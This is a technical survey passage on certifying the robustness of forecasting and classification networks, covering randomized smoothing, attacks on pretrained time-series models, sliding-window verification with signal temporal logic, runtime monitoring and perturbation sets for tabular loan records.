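### Feeding forecasts back as inputs

An autoregressive forecaster predicts one step, appends the prediction to its input and then predicts the next step. Even a feed-forward network becomes recurrent when used this way. Take a simple forecaster for hourly electricity load in megawatts:

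x̂(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) + 30.

The latest reading is 100 + a and the one before it is 100 + b, where the errors a and b each lie between −1 and 1. Without errors, the forecast is 100 at every step.

| Steps ahead | Forecast | True range | Interval bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 + 1.20a − 0.50b | 100 ± 1.70 | 100 ± 1.70 |
| 2 | 100 + 0.94a − 0.60b | 100 ± 1.54 | 100 ± 2.54 |
| 3 | 100 + 0.53a − 0.47b | 100 ± 1.00 | 100 ± 3.90 |

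For the second step, the inputs are the first forecast, uncertain by 1.70, and the latest reading, uncertain by 1. Interval arithmetic gives 1.2 × 1.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.54, which is too wide because both inputs contain a and part of the error cancels. The third step uses the first two forecasts and gives 1.2 × 2.54 + 0.5 × 1.70 = 3.90. After 24 steps the interval bounds are about ±28,000 MW, while the true range is less than ±0.001 MW. Tracing every forecast back to a and b removes this wrapping effect in the linear example, but in a neural network each pass adds relaxation error.

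Sometimes the errors do grow. If each forecast is 1.05 times the previous value, an error of 1 becomes 3.2 after 24 steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) analyses a forecaster called Spacetime under assumptions that make its forecasts a linear function of its input. The largest change that an input perturbation of Euclidean norm 1 can cause is then the largest singular value of the matrix that maps inputs to forecasts. The paper's bound on this value can grow exponentially with the input length and with the number of steps forecast. It concludes that long forecasts are robust only if the model remains stable when its output is fed back as input.

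Probabilistic forecasters often draw a random value at each step and feed it back into the model. A normal distribution has no largest value, so no finite box contains every possible draw. A verifier could fix the random numbers in advance and certify the resulting path, but the certificate wouldn't cover the predicted distribution. Models that forecast all future steps in one pass avoid both problems.

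### Smoothing a probabilistic forecaster

Randomized smoothing gave the first guarantees for probabilistic forecasters. Yoon and colleagues applied it to DeepAR, an autoregressive model that forecasts by sampling possible futures. They add fresh Gaussian noise to the past readings before sampling each path, and the collected paths make up the smoothed forecast.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and G(r) the smoothed probability that the next value is at most r. For a very small disturbance δ, the Wasserstein distance is at most

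(‖δ‖/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr,

where φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s, so each unit of disturbance changes the forecast by at most s/σ. For a forecaster that repeats the last reading, s equals σ and the bound is 1, which is exact. A corollary extends the guarantee to disturbances of any size, but only shows that a suitable constant exists.

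When new data arrives, Yoon and colleagues add the noise to the new readings and to the forecasts fed back into the model, but not to the older history. They tested this by multiplying one new reading by factors between 0.1 and 10. Smoothing often made the later forecasts more consistent when the factor was extreme.

Against attacks on the history, smoothing usually helped when the attack was moderate or strong, but sometimes slightly increased the error when the attack was weak. Training DeepAR on noisy data helped at every attack strength and, unexpectedly, also tended to improve accuracy when there was no attack. Much of the practical benefit came from this training, although only the smoothed models have a guarantee.

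Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to forecasters that read d series at once. For a disturbance of any size, they proved that

|G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ (√d/σ) · ‖δ‖,

where G_δ is the smoothed distribution after the disturbance. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is empty once ‖δ‖ reaches σ/√d. With the ten series in their experiments, that happens at 0.32σ, counted over all readings together.

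The factor √d is unnecessary. G(r) is the average, over the noise, of a number between 0 and 1. Moving the centre of the noise by δ changes this average by at most 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, which never exceeds 0.4‖δ‖/σ. For ten series, this bound is about eight times tighter than the published one. The percentile formula for smoothed anomaly scores also applies to forecasts and bounds them directly. If ‖δ‖ is 0.25σ, the median of the disturbed forecast lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the undisturbed one.

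In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker tried to change the forecast for one series without altering that series. The table gives the weighted quantile loss, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts, for one of ten electricity series. The model in the last column was trained against a simulated attacker and has no certificate.

| Other series attacked | No defence | Noise in training | Noise in training, then smoothing | Trained against attacker |
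| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

Smoothing added little to noisy training. With all nine other series under attack, the smoothed model did no better than the undefended one. Training against the attacker worked much better on the traffic data, where the loss under the strongest attack was 0.197, compared with 0.464 without a defence and 0.424 with smoothing.

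Both studies measured errors under attack, so they don't show how tight the guarantees are in practice. They also used noise proportional to each reading, while the theorems assume noise of fixed strength. A disturbance that changes a reading therefore also changes the amount of noise added to it, which the theorems don't cover. For series that are always positive, adding noise of fixed strength to the logarithms would solve this problem.

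The nearest successor seems to be *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026). It smooths a network with a single numerical output by averaging over Gaussian noise, and centres the certificate on the model's prediction. A user could apply it to one future step at a time, or to a summary such as tomorrow's peak load, but it doesn't certify a predicted distribution.

### Attacks on pretrained models

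The forecasting models in these studies were trained on the kind of data they were meant to predict. Newer pretrained models are trained on large collections of series from many fields and then forecast an unfamiliar series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of these pretrained models on eight datasets covering energy, traffic, weather, sales and other fields.

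The models read 128 past values, and the attacker could change the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. One attack, projected gradient descent, needs access to the model's internals. Another, SimBA, needs only the model's outputs, because it tries changes in randomly chosen directions and keeps those that increase the error. The table shows how much each attack increased the forecast error, averaged over the budgets and the eight datasets.

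| Model | Forecasts made | Gradient attack | SimBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM | step by step | +3,305% | +224% |
| TimeMoE | step by step | +31% | +77% |
| UniTS | all at once | +47% | +7% |
| Moirai | all at once | +92% | +40% |
| Chronos | step by step | not possible | +43% |
| TabPFN-TS | all at once | not possible | +135% |

Standard gradient attacks don't work on Chronos and TabPFN-TS because both models sort values into discrete bins. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. On TimeMoE, SimBA did more damage than the gradient attack despite using less information, so the gradient attack must have missed some errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gating, which sends inputs to different sub-networks, disrupts the gradients.

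The size of the permitted changes is harder to judge because the paper limits each change to ε times the variance of the window, with ε from 0.25 to 1. Variance is in squared units, so the limit depends on the unit of measurement. A load with a standard deviation of 10 kW has a variance of 100, so ε = 0.25 permits changes of 25 kW, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the same load is measured in megawatts, the limit is only 0.0025 standard deviations. If the software first rescales every series to a variance of 1, the limits are 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. These are still two to eight times the noise in CERN's main test, so the perturbations are not "minimal", as the paper's abstract calls them.

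Readings near the start of the forecast had the most influence. Attacks could also push a forecast towards a chosen shape. For TimesFM, the gradient attack moved the forecast, on average, 58% of the way to an upside-down version of the original, and about 80% of the way to a version with a steady drift added. Changing only part of a forecast was harder.

Longer inputs improved ordinary accuracy but made attacks more effective. With half the readings open to attack, extending the input from 128 to 512 steps raised the error under the gradient attack more than sevenfold. But the attacker could then change 256 readings instead of 64, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a longer input from that of a larger attack. Larger models were generally more vulnerable to gradient attacks, although the 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM did worse than the 500-million-parameter version. Size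 had no consistent effect under SimBA.

*TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasters on structural faults, which disrupt patterns such as periodicity or the way channels move together. On clean data, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the better models, with mean squared errors between 0.52 and 0.68. Under faults, their average errors rose to between 153 and 166. These were the three highest of all 21 in absolute terms, so the result does not depend on comparing them with their low clean errors. Chronos looked fairly robust under SimBA but very fragile under these faults, so a ranking from one kind of disturbance may not hold for another.

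### How verifiers bound attention

Most of these models are Transformers, so a deterministic certificate has to bound attention. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) defines an attention head by three matrices. They turn the numbers for each time step into a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. For a given query, the head computes a score for every step j by multiplying q and kⱼ element by element and adding up the products. It then converts the scores s₁ to s_K into weights with the softmax function,

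aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

and returns the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + a_K v_K.

The input affects the queries, keys and values, so both the scores and the weighted average contain products of uncertain numbers. As with LSTM gates, a verifier can enclose each product between planes. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then

xy ≥ ly + mx − lm,

and the gap between the two sides is (x − l)(y − m). Doubling the noise can therefore quadruple the error, and the errors of all products in a score add up.

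Softmax loosens the bounds further because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the weights sum to 1. Suppose three time steps have the values 10, 20 and 30, and each score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Each weight then lies between 0.16 and 0.58. Interval arithmetic allows all three weights to be at their lowest or highest at once, so it bounds the weighted average between 9.3 and 34.6, although no weighted average of these values can be below 10 or above 30. The true range is 16.4 to 23.6.

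Raising a step's score raises the average only if that step's value is above the current average. At the maximum, therefore, all steps above the average have their highest score and all others their lowest. Finding the exact range only requires sorting the K steps by value and trying K − 1 cut-off points, instead of 2ᴷ combinations.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses an exact solution of this problem inside CROWN-style bound propagation. In selected tests on small attention layers, it took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.8 to 19.2 seconds for a method that relaxes softmax with linear bounds. The solution is exact only if the scores vary independently, so the method still loses the dependence between scores that share an input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) targets false alarms caused by loose convex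 bounds. Its refinement gave significantly tighter results on most tasks but required more computation.

### From language models to forecasters

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a test on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At the largest radius tested, 0.002, the method certified GPT-2's next word or word fragment for 20 of 50 text samples.

These are not strict proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% at the same radius, but an attack changed the output for two samples that the method had certified at smaller radii. Raising the factor to 2 removed these failures, and the attack found no others in 150 GPT-2 cases.

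Pretrained forecasters lack certificates partly because other parts of the forecasting pipeline are harder to handle than model size. The smallest versions of Chronos and Moirai have 8 million and 13.8 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-2. But the GPT-2 test starts from the vectors that represent the text and covers a single prediction. A forecaster starts from raw readings, and all six models rescale each window by its own statistics, which loosens the bounds before the first layer. Zhang and colleagues' short forecasts have up to 48 steps and their long ones up to 720, and each step needs an upper and a lower bound. In the step-by-step models, the bounds on early forecasts also become input ranges for later ones.

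Individual designs add their own difficulties. In TimeMoE, a small disturbance can change which sub-networks process the input, so a verifier has to cover every possible selection. Chronos sorts readings into bins, so a small change may have no effect, but it can also push a reading near the edge of a bin into the next one. A change in the window's mean can move many readings into different bins at once. Models that group readings into patches are easier to verify in one respect, because they have fewer attention scores. An attention head can have 262,144 scores for 512 separate readings, but only 256 if those readings are grouped into 16 patches of 32.

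The tools are also incomplete. NNV3 lacks support for attention and, according to Tumlin and colleagues, does not yet handle autoregressive models, though they have started work on Transformers. α,β-CROWN supports more architectures and might accept an unrolled forecaster, but no one seems to have published a certificate for a pretrained forecasting model from it or any other deterministic verifier.

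*GeoCert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a counterexample. It describes a forecaster that produces certificates as part of its computation and reaches certification rates of about 92% in the main comparison. But these certificates concern constraints built into the model's architecture, such as physical laws, and a forecast can obey a physical law and still change a great deal when a sensor is slightly wrong. The approach also requires a new model, so it can't certify an existing one. Some of the comparisons are hard to interpret because they give forecasting accuracy and training speed for α-CROWN, a verification method, not a forecaster.

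Smoothing could provide a certificate for any of the six pretrained models today, because it needs only their outputs. Suppose each of 128 readings can be wrong by up to 0.12 standard deviations, as in the CERN test. The total disturbance is then at most 0.12 × √128 = 1.36 standard deviations. If a user adds noise of one standard deviation to many copies of the window and takes the median forecast for each future step, smoothing guarantees that the median stays between about the 9th and 91st percentiles of the noisy forecasts, apart from sampling error. Each model would have to be tested to see whether this band is narrow enough to be useful and how much the noise reduces accuracy. Zhang and colleagues leave certified robustness to future work.

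## Alarms and decisions based on many overlapping windows

A monitoring system moves a window along the sensor stream, usually one time step at a time, and operators or software respond to the resulting series of labels or scores, rarely to a single output. During a collimator scan at CERN, for example, operators look for a peak in the curve of channeling probabilities, which gains one point with each new reading. A window there has up to 630 time steps, so one disturbed reading can affect up to 630 outputs in a row.

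Certificates for single windows are poorly suited to such decisions. Suppose a verifier certifies 950 of the 1,000 windows in a scan. If the other 50 are scattered, noise may cause only isolated errors that nobody acts on, but if they are adjacent, the same noise could hide the whole peak. The certified share is 95% in both cases. The DTW certificates for anomaly detectors have the same limitation, since each covers one window.

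Certifying every window would rule out both kinds of error, but most decisions don't require it. The label has to change somewhere as a peak enters or leaves the window, and near that point the scores are almost equal, so some windows there can't be certified even at very low noise. Yet a label change one or two windows late would do no harm.

### Readings that several windows share

A small example shows what goes wrong when a verifier treats overlapping windows separately. A peak detector reads three values and computes how far the middle one lies above the average of its neighbours. It reports a peak if the difference is at least 0.3. The recorded signal is (0, 2, 2, 0), which gives two windows with these margins:

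m₁ = x₂ − (x₁ + x₃)/2 − 0.3 = 0.7
m₂ = x₃ − (x₂ + x₄)/2 − 0.3 = 0.7

Each reading can be wrong by up to 0.4, and the system needs a peak report from at least one window. The worst cases for the two windows are:

| | Worst case for window 1 | Worst case for window 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.4 | not in window |
| x₂ | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| x₃ | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| x₄ | not in window | 0.4 |
| Margin | −0.1 | −0.1 |

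Neither window has a certificate, so verifying them separately cannot rule out that both miss the peak. But that would require x₂ to be 1.6 and 2.4 at the same time. In any real signal, the average of the two margins is (x₂ + x₃ − x₁ − x₄)/4 − 0.3, which is never below 0.3, so at least one window always reports the peak.

Fink and colleagues call disturbed windows consistent if they agree on every reading they share. An adversarial sequence is a run of consistent windows that are all misclassified. The sequence is maximal if no further window can be added, and smooth if the class probabilities change only slightly from one window to the next. The noise limits at CERN are proportional to each window's standard deviation, so the noise on a shared reading must stay within the strictest limit among the windows that contain it.

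Fink and colleagues also show that checking whether a sequence can continue is an ordinary robustness problem. Once the disturbed window is fixed, only the newly arriving reading can vary. In CERN's noise model, this reading has three weights, so a verifier could split their ranges finely. But proving that one sequence must stop doesn't establish a maximum length for false alarms, because a different disturbance of the earlier readings might produce a longer run.

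### Two requirements in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on how signals behave over time. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) gives the example of a building whose temperature may leave its allowed range only for a limited period. An STL formula combines inequalities about the signal at one moment using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. G ("always") requires a condition to hold at every step of an interval, and F ("eventually") requires it to hold at one or more steps.

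Let d be the channeling score in a window minus the highest other score, so that the classifier reports channeling when d is positive. Two useful requirements are:

- A sustained detection eventually occurs: F_[0,T] G_[0,k] (d ≥ 0). At some window a detection starts that continues for k more windows.
- A false alarm never lasts more than k steps: G_[0,T] F_[0,k] (d < 0). Every run of k + 1 windows includes at least one without a detection.

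T is the last window at which a run of k + 1 windows can start. The two formulas are negations of each other. The detection requirement applies to scans that pass through the correct angle, and the false-alarm requirement applies to all other scans.

STL also assigns a number to how clearly a signal meets a requirement. A positive number means that the signal meets the requirement, and a negative one means that it doesn't. Researchers usually call this number the robustness of the formula, but "satisfaction value" avoids confusion with the robustness of a network. The inequality d ≥ 0 has the value d, and "not" reverses the sign. "And" and G take the smallest of the values they combine, while "or" and F take the largest.

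Take k = 2 and six windows with margins −0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The operator G finds the smallest margin in each run of three:

| Windows | Margins | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | −0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.1 |

F then takes the largest of these, 0.2, so the scan contains a sustained detection. If there were no real channeling, the false-alarm requirement would have the value −0.2, because the alarm lasted three steps. A minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs, so the detection remains under any noise that changes every margin by less than 0.2.

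### Searching for a signal that breaks the requirement

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and Katoen (2026) propose a method for checking such requirements in *Verifying STL Properties of Sliding-Window Neural Classifiers under Adversarial Perturbations*, a workshop paper announced in RWTH Aachen's *Paper at RExAI 2026*. The method first searches for a disturbed signal that violates the formula and, if it finds none, tries to prove that none exists.

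The search disturbs the whole scan rather than each window separately, so overlapping windows have the same values for the readings they share. The network computes a margin for every window, and the STL rules combine these margins into one satisfaction value. Gradient descent then changes the disturbance to lower that value. If the value becomes negative, the disturbed scan is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on that scan.

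The gradients have to pass through the formula's minima and maxima. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) already did this to train networks, adding a penalty whenever a network's output violated a formula. An attack uses the same gradients to change the signal instead of the network's weights.

A plain minimum or maximum passes the gradient to only one window. In the six-window example, window 4 alone determines the value of 0.2, so the search lowers its margin first. This works well in that example, but if a scan contains several separate detections, the search has to break each one, and progress on one can undo progress on another. Smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, which Baird and colleagues list among existing methods for designing controllers, would spread the gradient over more windows.

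Before the workshop paper, Fink and colleagues had shown that a single disturbance can mislead the CERN classifier over a run of windows. They took one recording containing all three classes and optimised a disturbance, within the same noise limits as in their main test, to reduce the probability of channeling in windows 190 to 205. The label changed from "channeling" to "partial well" throughout the targeted region, while the rest of the trace looked unchanged.

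It is not surprising that the error persisted, because windows 190 and 205 share 615 of their 630 steps if both are full length. Fink and colleagues expected an error to last when the window already contains the readings that influence the output most, since one new reading then changes little. They also expected some errors to disappear as the window moves, if they depend on parts of the network that respond differently to a shifted signal.

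The experiment is a proof of concept on a single recording. It doesn't measure how many scans are vulnerable or how little noise would be enough. The algorithm was designed to make the model misclassify as many of the chosen windows as possible, but it didn't guarantee the longest or smoothest sequence.

### Proving that no such signal exists

If the search fails, the method computes lower and upper bounds on each window's margin, as a verifier would for a single-window certificate. Interval STL then combines these bounds using rules defined by Baird and colleagues. The lower bound of a minimum is the smallest of the lower bounds, and its upper bound is the smallest of the upper bounds. For a maximum, the rules use the largest of each instead. The verdict is "true" if the final interval contains no negative numbers, "false" if it contains only negative numbers, and "undefined" otherwise.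 Baird and colleagues proved that the interval always contains the true satisfaction value, so "true" and "false" verdicts are reliable if the margin bounds are.

Suppose a verifier returns these bounds for the six windows:

| Window | Margin without noise | Bounds under noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.4 |
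| 5 | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The satisfaction value for a sustained detection then lies between −0.1 and 0.4, so the verdict is undefined. Windows 4 and 5 both lack a certificate, but only window 4 needs one. If a slower, more precise verifier raised window 4's lower bound above zero, windows 2 to 4 would prove the requirement regardless of window 5.

For formulas like this one, Baird and colleagues' result implies that the interval is already as narrow as possible if each margin can vary independently, so better rules for combining the intervals wouldn't help. The remaining error comes from the bounds on the network and from ignoring the readings that the windows share. In the peak-detector example, both margins range from −0.1 to 1.5. Interval STL gives the same range for the larger of the two and returns "undefined", although the larger margin never falls below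 0.3.

The method therefore refines its description of the windows where it is too loose for a verdict, a strategy known as abstraction refinement. It can do this by splitting the range of an input and checking each part. For the peak detector, one split at x₂ = 2 is enough:

- If x₂ is between 2 and 2.4, m₁ is at least 2 − (0.4 + 2.4)/2 − 0.3 = 0.3.
- If x₂ is between 1.6 and 2, m₂ is at least 1.6 − (2 + 0.4)/2 − 0.3 = 0.1.

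In each case, one window reports the peak, which proves the requirement. But the number of cases can double with every input the verifier splits. CERN's windows 190 to 205 cover up to 645 time steps, so its noise model has 1,935 weights for this stretch.

The other option is to keep linear bounds on each margin in terms of the shared readings, which restores the dependencies between windows. The verifier can use linear programming to check whether any one signal could make all the relevant margins negative. The peak detector's margins are already linear and their average is at least 0.3, so the proof needs no splitting. For a neural network, the linear bounds are only approximate, so the check may still fail.

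Relational verification, which compares several runs of one network, can tighten these bounds. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, point out that linking only the inputs gives imprecise results, because the runs' hidden layers are related too. Their verifier, RACoon, links the runs at every layer. One of the properties it checks is robustness to a single disturbance added to many different inputs. Overlapping windows also share a disturbance, but it appears one position earlier in each new window.

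*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the difference between the values of the same neuron in two runs. If the difference before a ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, the usual straight-line bounds allow the outputs to differ by 0.5 even when the inputs are equal. Splitting at a difference of zero removes this error. On 817 problems involving aircraft advisories and images, the method outperformed splitting individual neurons, but it is still incomplete.

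It would need changes for sliding windows. The same neuron in two adjacent windows reads different moments, so its values can differ by as much as the signal changes in one step. In a convolutional network, matching neurons that read the same moment would be better, because their values are equal except near the edges of the window. But per-window normalisation prevents this, since it gives the same reading a different value in each window.

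Sharing calculations across overlapping windows could greatly reduce the computation needed. For the 16 windows in the CERN demonstration, a verifier would have to bound about 4.2 million values that pass through a ReLU. If the network used fixed normalisation constants, the verifier could bound most of these once for the whole stretch, leaving roughly 268,000 plus corrections at the edges. The workshop paper presents the proof half only as a proposal and doesn't study how it scales.

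### Statistical runtime verification

Runtime verification checks a system while it operates. Statistical versions use past recordings to bound the probability that a requirement fails, rather than guarantee the worst case. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues introduced one for signal temporal logic (STL) in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022). It assumes no particular probability distribution, and they tested it on a simulated F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

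The principle is easiest to see for completed scans. Suppose CERN computed the satisfaction value of the detection requirement for 199 past scans that the classifier wasn't trained on. If these scans and the next one come from the same process, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 200. The chance that it is among the lowest ten is therefore 10 in 200, so the tenth-lowest past value is a lower bound for the next scan with a probability of at least 95%. If that value is positive, the requirement will probably hold for the next scan.

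This calculation treats the network and its preprocessing as a black box, so normalisation causes no difficulty, and it needs no perturbation set. But it covers noise only as it usually occurs, whereas a proof covers the worst disturbance in the set, however unlikely. The 95% is also an average over possible scans and possible sets of past recordings, so it isn't a guarantee for the particular scan on the screen, as a proof would be.

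The calculation requires the scans to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 200 is equally likely. Windows from a single scan aren't exchangeable, because neighbours are nearly identical and the signal changes systematically as the crystal turns. A thousand windows from one scan therefore count as only one recording.

The guarantee can also apply either to one randomly chosen time step or to all time steps of an episode at once. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. At a level of 90%, the first kind allows a monitor to be wrong at 10% of the steps in every episode, so an automatic alarm could make an error in every scan.

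The stronger guarantee makes the monitors more conservative. One of their monitors had to confirm from camera images that a robot had kept enough clearance ahead over the last five time steps, which was always true in the test data. The monitor confirmed this at 96.7% of the steps with the guarantee for a random step, but at only 49.8% with the guarantee for whole episodes. On recordings of real traffic from Waymo, the share fell from 96.9% to 64.1%.

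Many systems have to judge whether a requirement is met before the recording is complete. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) predict the rest of the signal and compute the satisfaction value of the prediction. They then subtract from that value a safety margin derived from prediction errors on past recordings.

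Their method also allows the system to behave somewhat differently in operation than in the past data. In a simulation, a drone had to avoid the ground and 14 obstacles and reach a goal within 120 steps. An LSTM predicted its path from step 50. The drone's reference speed was 6 in the calibration data and 5.9 in the test. Zhao and colleagues estimated the resulting shift at 0.172 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

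They aimed for an 80% guarantee with 500 calibration flights. Without a shift, the safety margin would be the 401st-smallest error. Allowing for the shift raises it to the 487th-smallest. Over 50 repetitions, the adjusted bound typically held for more than 80% of test flights.

For this measure of shift, the allowed failure probability must be larger than the shift. With a shift of 0.172, no amount of calibration data can support a guarantee of 83% or more, and a guarantee of 99% would require a shift below 0.01. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift from test flights, which an engineer wouldn't have before deployment. An aging sensor or a new load on a machine could easily shift the data beyond the assumed limit.

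Engineers can also combine proof with statistics. *pacSTL* (2025) applies interval STL to ranges derived from data that hold with a stated probability. For a sliding-window classifier, an engineer could instead compute a proven lower bound on the satisfaction value for each of the 199 past scans and take the tenth-lowest bound. If that bound is positive, with probability at least 95% the next scan will meet the requirement under every disturbance in the perturbation set. This would need a verifier that can bound whole scans, which the CERN classifier does not yet have.

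## What counts as a small change to a table record

Sensor readings are all measured quantities, so a slightly higher reading at least has a clear meaning. A table record mixes quantities with counts, categories and fields computed from other fields. Take this application for a loan:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Income | $48,000 a year |
| Age | 34 |
| Number of loans | 4 |
| Total debt | $12,000 |
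| Average debt per loan | $3,000 |
| Marital status | married |

To certify the lender's decision on this application, an image verifier would let each of the six fields vary by up to the same ε, which works badly for almost all of them.

### Units, whole numbers and formulas

As with sensor channels, rescaling the fields doesn't give a single ε the same meaning for each of them. Developers usually rescale each field so that its lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If incomes range from zero to $200,000, ages from 18 to 88 and the number of loans from zero to 20, an ε of 0.05 permits changes of up to $10,000, 3.5 years and one loan. A single customer in the training data with an income of $2 million would raise the permitted change in income to $100,000.

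The number of loans has to be whole, but the box contains applicants with 3.7 loans. Applicants can't change their date of birth, so age shouldn't vary at all.

The average debt causes a different problem because it is the total debt divided by the number of loans. Suppose the box allows 3 to 5 loans, a total debt of $11,000 to $13,000 and an average of $2,500 to $3,500. It contains a record with four loans, a debt of $13,000 and an average of $2,500, although the true average is $3,250. It also leaves out a possible applicant with three loans and $12,000 of debt, whose average is $4,000. As with z-normalised windows, the records that satisfy this formula take up none of the box's volume.

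### Half-married applicants

Categories have no natural distance between them. Numbering single, married, divorced and widowed from 1 to 4 would put "single" three times as far from "widowed" as from "married". Most models therefore use one-hot encoding, which represents a category as a vector with a 1 in that category's position and zeros elsewhere. Our applicant's status, "married", becomes (0, 1, 0, 0).

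A box with ε = 0.5 around this vector contains (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which encodes an applicant as half single and half married. It also contains (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whose entries sum to 2 instead of 1. For any ε below 1, the only valid status in the box is the original one. At ε = 1 the box contains all four valid statuses, but it also contains (1, 1, 1, 1), which assigns the applicant every status at once.

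A network may behave strangely on such inputs because it never saw any in training. Let s and m be the entries for "single" and "married", and suppose a network computes the score

1 − 4 · min(s, m)

and approves the loan if the score is positive. A ReLU network can compute this, since min(s, m) = s − max(s − m, 0). At least one of the two entries is zero for every real applicant, so the score is 1 and the network approves. For the half-married applicant the score is −1. A verifier would correctly report this as a counterexample, but no person could ever submit it.

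Requiring the four entries to sum to 1 doesn't rule out the half-married vector, whose entries also sum to 1. The reliable solution is to check each category separately. If three fields have 4, 10 and 50 possible values, that means checking 2,000 combinations, or 62 if at most one field may change.

### Sets that are too large or too small

Adding impossible records to a perturbation set never invalidates a proof, because a decision that stays the same for every point in the set also stays the same for the real records in it. But a reported violation may be an impossible record, so, as with the bearing estimator, someone has to check the counterexample. If it breaks the rules of the table, it is still unknown whether a real record can change the decision, and the verifier needs a tighter set or has to split the problem.

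If the set is too small, the proof is valid but covers too little, and this error is harder to notice. Suppose a verifier varies the total debt by up to $1,000 up or down but keeps the number of loans at 4 and the average at $3,000. The set contains infinitely many points, but only the original record obeys the formula, so the certificate covers a single applicant.

The box with an average of $2,500 to $3,500 leaves out some consistent records and includes impossible ones. Widening the average to between $2,200 and $4,333 would include every consistent record with 3 to 5 loans and $11,000 to $13,000 of debt. A proof would then be useful, but the box would contain even more impossible records.

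### Counting fields and limiting each one

One alternative to a box is to count changed fields. The lender might require the decision to stay the same despite errors in any two of income, loans, debt and marital status, with the average recalculated each time. This treats categories sensibly and needs only six proofs, one for each pair of fields. But it counts a change in income from $48,000 to $48,001 the same as a change to $4.8 million.

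Separate limits for each field avoid this. For example, the lender could let income change by up to 5%, debt by up to $500 and the number of loans by at most one, while allowing any marital status and keeping age fixed. Three possible numbers of loans and four marital statuses give twelve cases. In each case, only income and debt vary continuously, and the average is a fixed fraction of the debt. An ordinary verifier can check all twelve cases without including any impossible combinations of loans, debt and status.

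These limits suit honest mistakes, such as rounding or outdated information. They suit fraud less well because they let every field reach its limit at once, while a fraudster has to choose which fields to spend money on changing.

### What a change costs an attacker

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that a small distance is the wrong criterion for fraud. They ask whether raising a transaction from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or replacing an Android phone with an iPhone, and point out that a fraudster who succeeds with a large change is still a threat. They propose to limit the attacker's total cost instead:

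c₁(x₁, x₁′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′) ≤ ε,

where each term is the cost of changing one field from its old value to its new one. The costs can be in dollars and don't have to be symmetric.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) estimates such costs for fraudulent applications to a bank. A fake pay slip to support a different income costs about $10. Switching from a free email address to a paid one also costs about $10, but switching back costs $0.10. An impossible change has an infinite cost. With a budget of $10, an attacker can fake the income or buy the email address, but not both.

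The budget can also depend on what the attacker stands to gain. An attacker who would gain g dollars from a successful fraud and wants a profit of at least τ will spend at most g − τ. The model must withstand a much larger set of changes when the fraud is worth $2,000 than when it is worth $200. In Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso's experiments, defences that treated all records as equally valuable could weaken protection against attackers who seek profit. Defences designed for profit-seeking attackers worked well against them and against attackers who value all records equally.

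A lender doesn't know an attacker's exact costs, but a lower bound is enough for a valid proof. If the lender assumes $10 for a pay slip that costs $15, the perturbation set is larger than necessary and the proof still holds. If the price falls to $5, the proof no longer covers every attacker with the assumed budget.

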